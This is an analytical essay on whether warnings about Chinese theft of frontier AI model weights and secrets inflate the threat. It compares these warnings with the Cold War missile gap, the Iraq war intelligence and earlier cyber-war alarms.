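# Threat inflation and the focus on China in AI security debates

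## What AI companies protect and why China dominates the discussion

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. They hold things that rivals, criminals and governments want, and in the 2020s a debate has developed over how well the companies protect them. Much of the case for better protection rests on the claim that the Chinese state will otherwise steal the companies' work. Critics raise several objections to this claim, each of which needs its own evidence: that it overstates the danger, identifies the wrong attackers, serves people with other goals, or casts suspicion on researchers born in China.

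### What there is to steal

Most of the attention has gone to model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* that it focused on them because they are the product of all the expense of training. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture (its structure before training), which they might infer from the weights, and the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also escapes any limits and monitoring that the developer imposes on customers. The size of the weights helps the defender, because a frontier model's weights run to terabytes and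 a company can therefore keep them on a few servers and watch for large transfers.

Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training or running models, are far less bulky. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The idea changed the field, yet it could leak through an overheard phone call, or a person could memorize it and leave the building. A thief would get a method rather than a working model, but could use it in every model they train afterwards if they have the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Some methods keep their value for years, while others lose it within weeks because somebody else finds them independently.

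Source code lies between the weights and the algorithmic secrets. Like the weights, it is a set of files, but it is small, many engineers need to work with it every day, and it contains some of the algorithmic secrets in working form. An intruder can also use it to find weaknesses in a company's systems. RAND's 2024 scheme did not cover source code, although RAND called protecting it crucial.

Chip designs matter to companies that develop their own processors, such as Google, and to suppliers such as Nvidia. A stolen design is worth little to anyone who cannot manufacture it. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), an analysis by the security company Recorded Future, judged that China's industry probably still faced a bottleneck in making chips below 7 nanometres, which advanced AI needs. The theft of customer data (conversations, uploaded documents, account details) hurts the customers first.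 The data reveals almost nothing about how to build AI, but a blackmailer or spy can use it immediately.

The case for singling out China is stronger for algorithmic secrets than for model weights, although public warnings seldom separate the two. Almost anyone with enough computing power to run the weights can use them, including criminals. Algorithmic secrets are most useful to rivals that can already train large models. There are few of these, and China is the foremost outside the United States.

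### Attacker models

An attacker model is a defender's stated set of assumptions about who will attack, with what means and for what purpose. A company that expects a lone hobbyist will spend money differently from one that expects an intelligence agency. RAND's 2024 report offered AI companies and governments a common scale for these assumptions, with five classes of "operational capacity".

| Class | People and time | Budget for one operation | Typical attackers |
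|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
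| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Each class has a matching security level. SL1 describes a system that can probably stop an OC1 attack, SL2 one that can probably stop most OC2 attacks, and so on. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 also meets the requirements of SL1 and SL2. RAND's wording is weaker for SL5, which describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

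The classes sort attackers by capability, regardless of nationality or how likely any particular government is to attack. American agencies would fit the upper two classes just as Chinese ones would, and RAND based its sense of scale partly on a press report that US spy agencies ran 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. RAND put insiders, who misuse access that an employer or contractor gave them, in OC3 with criminal gangs because it judged the cost of defending against the two to be similar. An insider can also be working for a state, so a single theft may belong to more than one class.

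RAND built the scheme largely on judgement. It interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 methods of attack and asked how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. The scores roughly reflect the centre of opinion and are not calculated averages. The experts agreed far more about weaker attackers than about states. RAND warned that public records would understate what states can do, because many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of never became public. That may well be true, but it also means that outsiders cannot check the part of the scale on which the argument about China depends.

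Much of the work since 2024 has aimed at the top security level, SL5. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* (Institute for Security and Technology) describes a group of more than 50 participants from AI companies, data centres, chip suppliers and national security who are writing a technical plan for SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) is a first version of a standard for AI data centres. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who was lead author of the 2024 report, calls for a national programme to reach SL5.

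In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic secrets, listing 44 methods of attack instead of 38. Participants in their workshop worried most about human intelligence, which includes bribery, planted job candidates and employees who talk too much. The experts also rated several methods as feasible even for OC1 amateurs, including exploiting exposed passwords, careless configuration and former employees' knowledge. The framework sets out what defence against a given attacker would take, but deliberately leaves each company to decide which attacker to plan for. It therefore can't be used to determine whether companies should plan for China, and the choice to do so came from elsewhere.

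### How Chinese theft became the leading case

The FBI was warning American industry about Chinese theft well before AI companies became the main concern. In January 2022 Christopher Wray, then its director, called the campaign "more brazen, more damaging than ever before" and said that the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case about every 12 hours. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) later repeated both statements in the debate about AI. RAND inferred from Wray's April 2023 testimony to Congress that China had more than 175,000 hackers. The first figure counts cases that the FBI opened, not thefts that it proved. Both figures cover targets of every kind, so neither measures attacks on AI companies.

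In October 2022 the US government restricted the sale of advanced AI chips, and of the equipment for making them, to China. This changed the argument about theft, because a country that cannot buy enough hardware has more to gain from stolen weights and methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this point about methods. They cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models competed with leading American ones on several tests after training with far less computing power, as an example of what good methods can do for a developer short of chips, not as a case of stolen secrets.

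Essays and strategy papers then tied theft to the future balance of power. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that the leading companies had such poor security that they were in effect handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treated advanced AI as a matter of deterrence and non-proliferation, much as an earlier generation had treated nuclear weapons, and included the security of model weights as one part of the strategy.

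In an August 2025 essay that drew heavily on an April 2025 report by the firm Gladstone AI, the political scientist Arnold argued that Chinese intelligence services were "very likely" targeting American AI companies and probably already had access to important intellectual property, including model weights and architectures. He wanted something close to military-grade protection for the riskiest models, with federal vetting of staff. The essay is a fair example of the case at its strongest. Its hedges matter because it describes no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. It also gives Russia only one sentence, although Arnold calls Russia's intelligence services highly capable too.

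China's closeness to the United States in AI has increased the concern. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones. If the lead is that short, a single successful theft could erase much of it. The same figure strengthens the race argument, the claim that the United States must develop AI faster because China would otherwise lead.

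In 2026 the accusations became official. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes him as blaming foreign entities "principally based in China". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) opened its account of the same memo with "China-backed actors". The difference matters because being based in China is not evidence of government support, let alone government orders. In June President Trump signed a directive on military AI that included protection for frontier models against foreign theft, as The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reported. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the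 federal cybersecurity agency, also accused Chinese AI companies of distillation. *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (Moon, 2026) names DeepSeek and Moonshot among them. RAND's 2024 list of attack methods includes distillation, but distillation copies a model's behaviour without copying its weights, so an accusation of distillation is not evidence that anyone has taken the weights.

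A suspected case of traditional espionage came to light in November. Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine* reported that Jensen Huang lost his post as chief executive of Nvidia after admitting to an affair with a business associate whom US officials suspect of working with Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that the affair had compromised national security, and La Nouvelle Tribune's *Affaire Jensen Huang* (2026) noted that no public evidence supported the suspicion. Nvidia supplies chips and is not usually counted as a frontier AI company in this debate, but Mint reported that the scandal could help those in Washington who want tighter limits on chip sales. The US government announced further limits on 16 November, and The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reported them without linking them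 to the affair.

### Four charges against the focus on China

The charge of exaggeration, or threat inflation, is a factual claim that the warnings present Chinese theft as more likely, larger, more imminent or better documented than the available evidence supports. A person can accept part of this claim, for example by doubting China's strength in AI without doubting that it spies. Recorded Future compared American perceptions of Chinese AI to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when US leaders relied on inaccurate data about Soviet missiles, but the same analysis called it almost certain that China would continue its economic espionage.

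Misdirection can be a fair complaint even if every warning about China is accurate. The complaint is that China draws attention and money away from other attackers who deserve them more. RAND's own work partly supports this, since RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2, a level that does not defend against them. Defenders of the focus can reply that the levels are cumulative, so a company that prepares for Chinese intelligence will also stop ordinary criminals. This reply is sound if the company builds from the bottom up, but weaker if it spends its budget on isolated facilities while old passwords still work.

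Another charge is that talk of Chinese theft helps people who want faster AI development, more secrecy or stricter trade controls. On 12 November 2026, China's foreign ministry called the story of Chinese spies a pretext for technology restrictions. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai had already described the accusations of distillation as a new round of technology controls. Neither source is disinterested. If somebody benefits from a warning, that is a reason to check it more carefully, but neither the benefit nor the sincerity of the person giving the warning settles whether it is true.

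One charge against the focus on China is that it puts researchers under suspicion because of where they come from. Discussions of this charge tend to conflate three groups: Chinese nationals, who hold Chinese citizenship; the Chinese-born, who may have given it up decades ago; and people of Chinese heritage, who may never have lived in China. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China. That statistic is about education and matches none of the three groups exactly, but it suggests how much of the field a rule aimed at "China" could affect. The stricter levels in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' scheme call for vetting, travel restrictions and the reporting of relationships. None of these measures has to single out a nationality, so much depends on how employers and governments apply them. Even if the FBI is right about the scale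 of Chinese espionage, an employer still would not know how much, if at all, a particular engineer's birthplace affects the risk that engineer poses.

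## What threat inflation is and how to recognise it

Scholars of international relations use the term threat inflation for the exaggeration of a danger. The term became common after the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 on the basis of warnings that mostly proved false. Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins later applied it to warnings about cyber attacks. The most careful definitions came from the Iraq debate, but they can also be tested on the bomber gap and the missile gap of the 1950s, which they were not designed to cover.

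### Definitions

Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, accepted that assessing any threat involves some ambiguity and that a cautious official will lean towards the worse reading. He counted a claim as inflation, as opposed to ordinary caution, if it met any of four conditions:

- It goes beyond what disinterested experts would accept as plausible.
- It belongs to a consistent pattern of worst-case claims about matters that have little to do with one another. Honest analysis is unlikely to arrive at the worst case every time.
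- It relies on a double standard, so that alarming evidence needs less support than reassuring evidence.
- It is circular. In Kaufmann's example, officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons, and the supposed weapons as evidence of his intentions.

Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, defined inflation more simply, as an attempt by elites to create concern beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify. They noted that many scholars, including some of their contributors, found this definition imperfect. The word "attempt" implies a purpose, although some of the explanations in the book involve no intent to mislead. The charge that warnings about China are inflated relies on a broader definition, which leaves out motive and only compares the claim with the available evidence. By this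 definition, an honest person can inflate a threat, and so can someone who claims to know what they have only guessed, even if they later turn out to be right.

Threat inflation differs from lying, which requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false. An unnamed Bush administration official told ABC News that "we were not lying" about Iraqi weapons and that it was "just a matter of emphasis". In his January 2003 State of the Union address, President Bush said British intelligence had reported that Iraq was trying to buy uranium from Niger. The British had reported this, but the CIA had told the White House nearly a year earlier that the story was not credible. Robin (2013), in *Bush Did Not Simply Lie in the Run-up to the Iraq War*, found this kind of argument more disturbing than plain lying, because it was well within the usual way both left and right discuss national security.

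The Iraq debate also involved misdirection. Kaufmann observed that after the 11 September 2001 attacks, the president's authority helped to focus public fear on Iraq, which undercut proposals to deal with al-Qaeda first. This criticism would apply even if every claim about Iraq's weapons had been true.

Threat inflation is hard to distinguish from a reasonable warning that did not come true. A forecaster who correctly gives each of 20 unrelated dangers a 10% chance should expect about 18 of them never to happen. Where records survive, historians can look for inflation without relying on hindsight, by comparing what officials told the public with what their own analysts were telling them in the same months. Some scholars conclude that outsiders can seldom tell afterwards which estimates were implausible at the time, but this goes too far when such records exist.

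### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the mid-1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range jet bombers. A Soviet air show in 1955 had made the Soviet fleet look much larger to foreign observers than it was. In 1956, by the usual account, analysts counted the bombers at one airbase in photographs from a U-2 spy plane and assumed that other bases held similar numbers, when the whole fleet was at that one. Projections ran to hundreds of aircraft, but Soviet factories only ever built about 125 of the Myasishchev M-4, the bomber behind much of the alarm. By 1960 further U-2 flights had shown that there was no gap. The US Air Force meanwhile expanded its own fleet to a peak of more than 2,500 bombers.

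The first estimates look like honest mistakes, since the Soviet government had staged a deception and analysts had little other evidence. Anyone who repeated those estimates after seeing the later photographs was inflating the threat.

The missile gap is better documented. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, and in February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that such missiles were in mass production. American intelligence agencies then projected how many launchers the Soviet Union would have. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a CIA collection of histories and declassified documents, compares those projections with the numbers that analysts later established.

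| Date | Launchers that existed | Agencies' joint projection | Air Force projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140 to 200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250 to 350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350 to 450 | 640 |

The joint projection for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high, but Bird and Bird call the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". That seems fair for the joint figures, since the agencies had only a few flight tests, rough guesses about factory capacity and Khrushchev's boasts to work from. In June 1961 the CIA (1961) acknowledged that its missile figures relied much more on indirect evidence than its bomber figures did.

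The Air Force's position is harder to defend. In early 1960 a working group from several agencies examined about 95 places where the Soviet Union might have deployed ICBMs. It confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam, and rated four other places as possible and none as probable. CIA analysts reasoned that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, and should have left traces. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence, and later that year it raised its projections while the other agencies cut theirs. It would have taken the discovery of missiles as confirmation of the threat, but it blamed the failure to find them on poor searching, which is close to Kaufmann's double standard.

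Satellite photographs and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, settled most of the argument in 1961. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) records that the agencies cut their estimate in September to between 10 and 25 launchers. They forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, and the true number was 91. The Air Force dissented again, estimating about 50 launchers for 1961 and 250 for 1963. One of its four main reasons was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy" indicated a substantial missile force. This infers weapons from hostility, which is half of the circular reasoning that Kaufmann later described.

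Much of the uncertainty disappeared from the debate in Washington. In 1959 the Secretary of Defense, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said that there was no gap. He explained that analysts were now estimating what the Soviet Union intended to build, not what it could build, but senators suspected a trick. Both men may have reported their estimates accurately, but many of those who warned of a missile gap treated an estimate of what the Soviet Union could have as a prediction of what it would have.

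### The Iraq war debate

Kaufmann tested his definition by comparing the Bush administration's public claims with what intelligence agencies and inspectors had reported.

| Public claim | What analysts had reported | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|
| Vice President Cheney: Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would have weapons "fairly soon" | CIA: at least four to eight years from enough material for a bomb | The Iraq Survey Group, the American search team, found no significant steps after 1998 to build weapons |
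| Officials: Iraq's imported aluminium tubes were suitable only for enriching uranium | The State Department's intelligence bureau: not intended for nuclear use | UN inspectors judged nuclear use "highly unlikely" and the tubes consistent with artillery |
| Bush: Iraq possesses chemical and biological weapons | Defense Intelligence Agency: no reliable information on whether Iraq was making or storing chemical weapons | American search teams reported no evidence of such weapons |
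| Cheney: a credible report placed a 11 September hijacker with an Iraqi spy in Prague | FBI and CIA: no such meeting | Bush conceded that he had no evidence of Iraqi involvement in the attacks |

Kaufmann concluded that the claims about Iraq met all four of his conditions. The most persuasive part of his case is that officials chose the most alarming answer both to whether Iraq was enriching uranium and to whether one of its spies had met a hijacker, although the two questions are almost unrelated.

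Thrall and Cramer also describe realists who put more weight on uncertainty and ask how any leader could have known for sure that Iraq had no hidden weapons. This defence is stronger for chemical and biological weapons, which small and mobile facilities can produce, than for nuclear ones. Enrichment plants are large and fixed, and by 7 March 2003 UN inspectors had visited 141 sites without finding any sign of a revived nuclear programme. Even for chemical weapons, uncertainty justifies saying only that Iraq might have them, not Bush's flat assertion that it did.

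Kaufmann went too far when he wrote that none of the errors came from the intelligence agencies, only from officials who chose what suited them. His own notes list the agencies' joint estimate of October 2002 among the places where the claim about the aluminium tubes appeared, and the State Department bureau's objection was a dissent from that estimate. *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, describes a continuing dispute over whether the agencies exaggerated on their own or under pressure from the White House, though both could have happened.

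### Why people inflate threats

Secrecy helps whoever controls the secrets. In October 2002 the Bush administration published part of the joint estimate on Iraq but withheld 40 caveats and dissents, some of which it declassified only in July 2003. Nobody outside government could tell that the published part was unrepresentative. During the missile gap debate, secrecy worked against President Eisenhower because his opponents received leaks of alarming estimates.

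Officials and their informants may also have a stake in how large a threat appears. Bird and Bird found that the Air Force, which stood to gain from exaggerating Soviet strength, exaggerated it most. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they benefited from a low count of Soviet missiles, and their estimates were more accurate. In the Iraq case, the US government paid for intelligence from defectors linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that stood to benefit from Saddam Hussein's fall. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* argues more generally that the benefits of an ambitious foreign policy go to concentrated groups that promote themselves by inflating threats, while the costs are spread so thinly that few people organise against it.

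Democracies are supposed to correct such errors through open debate, but the press often depends on the officials it should be checking. In a study Kaufmann cites of American network news over two weeks in early 2003, more than half of the 393 people quoted about Iraq were US officials, and only 4% were Americans who expressed scepticism. Scholars still disagree about the causes of this failure. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007), an article in *Security Studies*, argues that neither presidential power nor fear after 11 September explains why the claims about Iraq succeeded.

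Finally, people make honest mistakes under uncertainty. Thrall and Cramer describe how leaders who cannot tell what a rival intends plan for the worst, and how people interpret new facts to fit what they expect. A common bias leads people to attribute a rival's arms purchases to an aggressive character but see their own as a response to provocation.

The cause of threat inflation matters because different causes need different remedies. Better evidence eliminated most of the supposed missile gap within months, as one would expect if ignorance was the main problem. In Iraq, four months of inspections also produced much better evidence, but the invasion went ahead.

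### When the danger is greater than people think

People who doubt a threat can also be wrong. Al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa in 1998 and the warship USS *Cole* in 2000. On 6 August 2001, President Bush's daily intelligence briefing included an item headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". Five weeks later, al-Qaeda's hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people. FPRI records two competing explanations. One is that the intelligence agencies failed to alert policymakers, and the other is that the White House ignored the warnings it received. The earlier bombings and the briefing are much better evidence that people underestimated the danger than the attack itself. The attack alone does not prove this, just as a year without an attack does not prove that a warning was inflated.

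Underestimating one danger can lead people to overestimate the next. Realists expect the largest overestimates after a surprise attack, and Kaufmann thought the shock of 11 September had made Americans less sceptical about Iraq. Officials used alleged past failures to discredit cautious analysts. In September 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, told Congress that experts had been wrong before the 1991 Gulf War when they estimated that Iraq was five to seven years from a nuclear weapon. According to Kaufmann, inspectors found after the war that Iraq had probably been four to five years from having enough uranium for one, so the experts had been roughly right.

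### Why over-warning can be rational

A danger can deserve an expensive defence even if it will probably never materialise. Suppose that an attack has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, and that a defence costing *C* would remove a fraction *r* of that loss. Without the defence the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the owner pays *C* and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. The defence is worth buying if it saves more than it costs, that is, if *prL* > *C*, or

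*p* > *C*/(*rL*).

A hypothetical company could spend $50 million on a defence that would halve a $5 billion loss from an attack. The defence is worth buying if the chance of attack is above a threshold of 2%, which is the $50 million cost divided by the $2.5 billion it would save. If somebody warns of a 20% chance when the true chance is 3%, they have inflated the threat almost sevenfold, but the purchase is still right because the defence saves an expected $75 million. If the true chance is 1%, it saves an expected $25 million, and the company loses by buying it.

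If the true probability of an attack is 3%, 97 in 100 such purchases would guard against an attack that never came. Those 97 purchases would not prove hysteria. Officials who give warnings may face even more lopsided incentives, since they can expect more blame for missing an attack than for raising a false alarm.

The case for the defence holds at an honest estimate of 3%, so nobody needs to say 20%. People exaggerate because they doubt that an honest figure will persuade anyone. *War in Iraq* (Freedman, 2004) describes a long tradition of overstatement by governments preparing the public for sacrifice. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) treats China and climate change as recent examples of persuasion by fear, which has risks as well as rewards.

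Exaggerating the risk does harm even if the first purchase is sound. A buyer who believes the 20% figure would pay up to $500 million for the same defence, when the true risk of 3% justifies no more than $75 million. The buyer may also neglect a cheaper defence against a likelier attacker. The result is just as sensitive to the other terms. If the defence would remove only a tenth of the loss, the threshold rises to 10%. *C* should also include more than the money spent. If slower research or the departure of good staff added the equivalent of another $50 million, the threshold would double to 4% and a true risk of 3% would no longer justify the purchase.

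### Questions to put to a threat claim

These cases suggest five questions for any warning, whether it concerns missiles or the theft of AI models.

- What exactly does the claim assert? "Could" differs from "will", and an attempt differs from a success. A claim with no probability or date is hard to compare with the cost of a defence.
- On what evidence does it rest? Direct observation deserves more weight than an inference from an adversary's hostility or boasts. Several reports may also go back to one informant.
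- Who can check it? Secret evidence may be sound, but somebody without a stake in the answer should have seen it, along with any dissents.
- What would refute it? If finding nothing only shows how well the enemy hides, no search can count against the claim. RAND's point that the most advanced state attacks rarely become public carries this risk.
- What is it used to justify? Fixing a careless password policy needs very little evidence of an attacker, while a measure that restricts people's work or liberty needs much more. In Iraq a suspicion of hidden weapons was enough to justify sending inspectors, but not enough to justify an invasion.

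## What earlier cyber warnings got right and wrong

Warnings about cyber attacks are a closer precedent for the AI debate than warnings about missiles or chemical weapons, and many are now old enough to compare with what followed. Between about 2008 and 2015, American officials warned of both a catastrophic attack on the country's infrastructure and the steady theft of its secrets. Several scholars thought the officials were exaggerating. So far the scholars have mostly been right about catastrophe, but the spying continued, and some later thefts were very large.

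### The demand for evidence

*Loving the Cyber Bomb* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) examined the evidence behind proposals to regulate the security of private networks. Brito and Watkins worked at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University that is generally sceptical of regulation. An influential 2008 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had claimed that the United States was losing a battle in cyberspace, based partly on evidence that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins compared a probe to trying a doorknob to see if it is locked, which even the least skilled hacker can do. Officials also disagreed on the number of probes. One congressman put it at more than a million a day for federal networks, while a Defense Department official gave 360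 million for his department alone.

The most popular warning was *Cyber War* (2010), a bestseller by Richard Clarke, a former presidential adviser on cybersecurity, and Robert Knake. They described an attack that a capable state could carry out in fifteen minutes, derailing trains, releasing clouds of chlorine gas and killing thousands of people. Brito and Watkins found that the evidence readers could check mostly concerned denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with requests until it stops responding. Clarke and Knake also linked hackers or malicious software to blackouts in the north-eastern United States in 2003 and in Brazil in 2007. An official American and Canadian inquiry had found no such cause for the 2003 blackout, and Brazilian investigators traced the 2007 blackout to soot on insulators.

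Clarke and Knake explained the lack of better evidence by suggesting that Russia was probably saving its best weapons for a conflict with NATO. Relying on anonymous sources, they also wrote that China had "laced" American infrastructure with logic bombs, hidden programs that an attacker can trigger later. Brito and Watkins called this speculation, but they accepted the evidence for Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, because anyone could examine its code. Stuxnet showed that such a weapon was possible, but one example could not show how likely anyone was to use one against an American power grid.

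They also saw the beginnings of a "cyber-industrial complex", in which contractors, officials and members of Congress all gain from alarm. They compared this to the B-70 bomber program of the 1950s, which had work under way in the home states of 70 of the 96 senators. They noted that Mike McConnell, a former director of the National Security Agency who often warned that the country would lose a cyber war, had become a vice president of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton.

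A critic at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy replied in *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either* that if thousands of people try your doorknob every day, you live in a bad neighbourhood. The critic thought the public should rely on cybersecurity experts, just as it funds the CIA without demanding an exact count of foreign spies. The critic conceded that contractors were chasing "cyberpork" and that the government classified too much, but said researchers had been discussing the problems long before the contractors arrived.

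The critic was right that profit does not disprove a threat. The comparison with the CIA is less convincing, because Brito and Watkins were objecting to new rules for private companies. Without evidence, nobody could tell how strict those rules should be. The critic also accused them of claiming that the only verifiable attacks were denial-of-service attacks, but they had said this only about the evidence in *Cyber War*.

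### Catastrophe, war and theft

Brito and Watkins took the phrase "cyber doom" from Sean Lawson, whose 2011 working paper *Beyond Cyber-Doom* looked at how modern societies cope when they lose vital services. Using evidence from the bombing of cities in the Second World War, blackouts and natural disasters, he found that people seldom panic and societies seldom collapse. Survivors improvise and help one another while engineers repair the damage. Lawson therefore wanted governments to focus more on resilience and less on military-style defence. His evidence applies better to local disasters than to a simultaneous attack on a whole country, because repair crews often come from places that still have power.

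Thomas Rid's 2012 article *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* drew on the military theorist Clausewitz to argue that an act of war must be potentially lethal, must be a means of compelling an enemy, and must serve a political goal. Rid knew of no cyber attack that met all three conditions, and he classed the known cases as sabotage, espionage or subversion. John Stone replied in 2013 that an act of war can destroy things without killing anyone, which would let some cyber attacks qualify. The dispute is partly about the definition of war, but the classification has practical consequences because governments that have no intention of fighting each other still spy on each other. *Shape or Deter Cyber Espionage*, an article published by the CIA, describes espionage as largely accepted between states.

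Lindsay (2015) raised similar doubts about the cyber threat from China. In *The Impact of China on Cybersecurity*, he accepted that China was infiltrating foreign targets but thought Americans exaggerated the danger. In *Exaggerating the Chinese Cyber Threat*, a policy brief based on the article, he warned that misperception could lead to miscalculation in a crisis and to a Chinese backlash against American companies.

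Lindsay's most original point was that China's ability to absorb stolen data was "questionable", especially in the most competitive industries. A spy agency that copies a mass of engineering files has to find the useful ones, translate them and get them to a factory that can use them. The factory then needs suitable materials, tools and staff, and the unwritten knowledge the original engineers gained through practice. In 2009, for example, anonymous officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that spies had copied terabytes of data about the F-35 fighter. Even with every drawing, the engineers who received the data would still have had to learn how to build the engine.

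Brenner (2015), a former head of US counterintelligence, objected in *Response to Jon Lindsay* that Lindsay had concentrated almost exclusively on operations by one military against another. The objection identifies a weakness, because private companies and local utilities run most of the power, water and telephone networks that an attacker might want to enter. It does not affect the argument about absorption, which also covers commercial secrets.

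### Loss estimates built on a few answers

Warnings about cybercrime often came with an estimate of its cost. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) showed that many of these estimates were unreliable. Most came from surveys that asked a few thousand people what they had lost and then scaled the answers up to the whole population. This works for voting intentions because every voter counts once, but in a survey of losses, a single victim with a large loss can outweigh all the others. In a 2006 survey of about 5,000 people, the US Federal Trade Commission discarded two answers that it judged to be mistaken. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to its estimate of the cost of identity theft, roughly tripling it.

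False answers also tend to push the total up. Someone who lost nothing can claim to have lost $50,000, but nobody can report a loss below zero to cancel this out.

A rough calculation suggests that one person's answer can greatly affect an estimate of cybercrime losses. The Benton Institute's *Cybercrime Surveys Aren't Telling Us What We Need to Know* cites a 2006 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 128 of 4,000 people said they had been victims. Herley calculated that the top 1% of these victims, in this case one person, accounted for 59% of the losses. Florêncio and Herley derive the same percentage from a Gartner phishing survey with a mean loss of $857 and a median of $200, assuming that losses follow a Pareto distribution, a standard model for very unequal quantities. When a survey of 4,000 people is used to estimate losses for a population of 200 million, each answer stands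 for 50,000 people.

| Victims counted | Losses in the sample | Losses scaled to the population |
|---|---|---|
| All 128 | $109,700 | $5.5 billion |
| The person with the largest loss | $64,700 | $3.2 billion |
| The other 127 | $45,000 | $2.2 billion |

If that one person exaggerated tenfold, the national estimate should have been about $2.6 billion instead of $5.5 billion.

Cybercrime losses may still be large. If everyone answers honestly, a small survey will usually miss the rare victims with the largest losses, so its estimate will be too low. But the surveys could not support the precise totals that people took from them, and *Sizing cybercrime* (2015) found that reliable figures were still lacking. An estimate of US losses from stolen AI secrets would be even less reliable, because there are so few frontier companies that one theft could make up nearly the whole total.

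### What happened after the warnings

Four large intrusions provide a test of the sceptics' views. The attributions in the table are those of American officials.

| Intrusion | Became public | Attributed to | What the intruders obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management (OPM) | June 2015 | China | Background-check records on 21.5 million people |
| SolarWinds | December 2020 | Russia | Access to nine federal agencies and about 100 companies through a tampered software update |
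| Volt Typhoon | May 2023 | China | Access to networks of energy, water, transport and communications providers |
| Salt Typhoon | Autumn 2024 | China | Call records and some private communications from American telephone companies |

None of these intrusions is publicly known to have cut off power, water or telephone service. Madnick, Pearlson and Siegel noted in *5 cybersecurity priorities that demand your attention* that there had been no "cyber Pearl Harbor" and that the American power grid was still standing. Attackers have done serious damage elsewhere. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, though Ukrainian engineers restored it within hours, much as Lawson would have expected. In 2017 the Russian worm NotPetya cost companies around the world billions of dollars.

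Some of the people who warned about cyber attacks are now warning about AI. In 2011 Leon Panetta, then CIA director, told Congress that the next Pearl Harbor could well be a cyber attack. He is also among the former officials interviewed for Axios' *How to protect against a major AI-enabled cyberattack*, which reports a consensus that such an attack is coming. AI has changed what attackers can do, so this warning could be right even though the earlier ones were false alarms. But a consensus among people who have expected a disaster for 15 years is not strong evidence for it.

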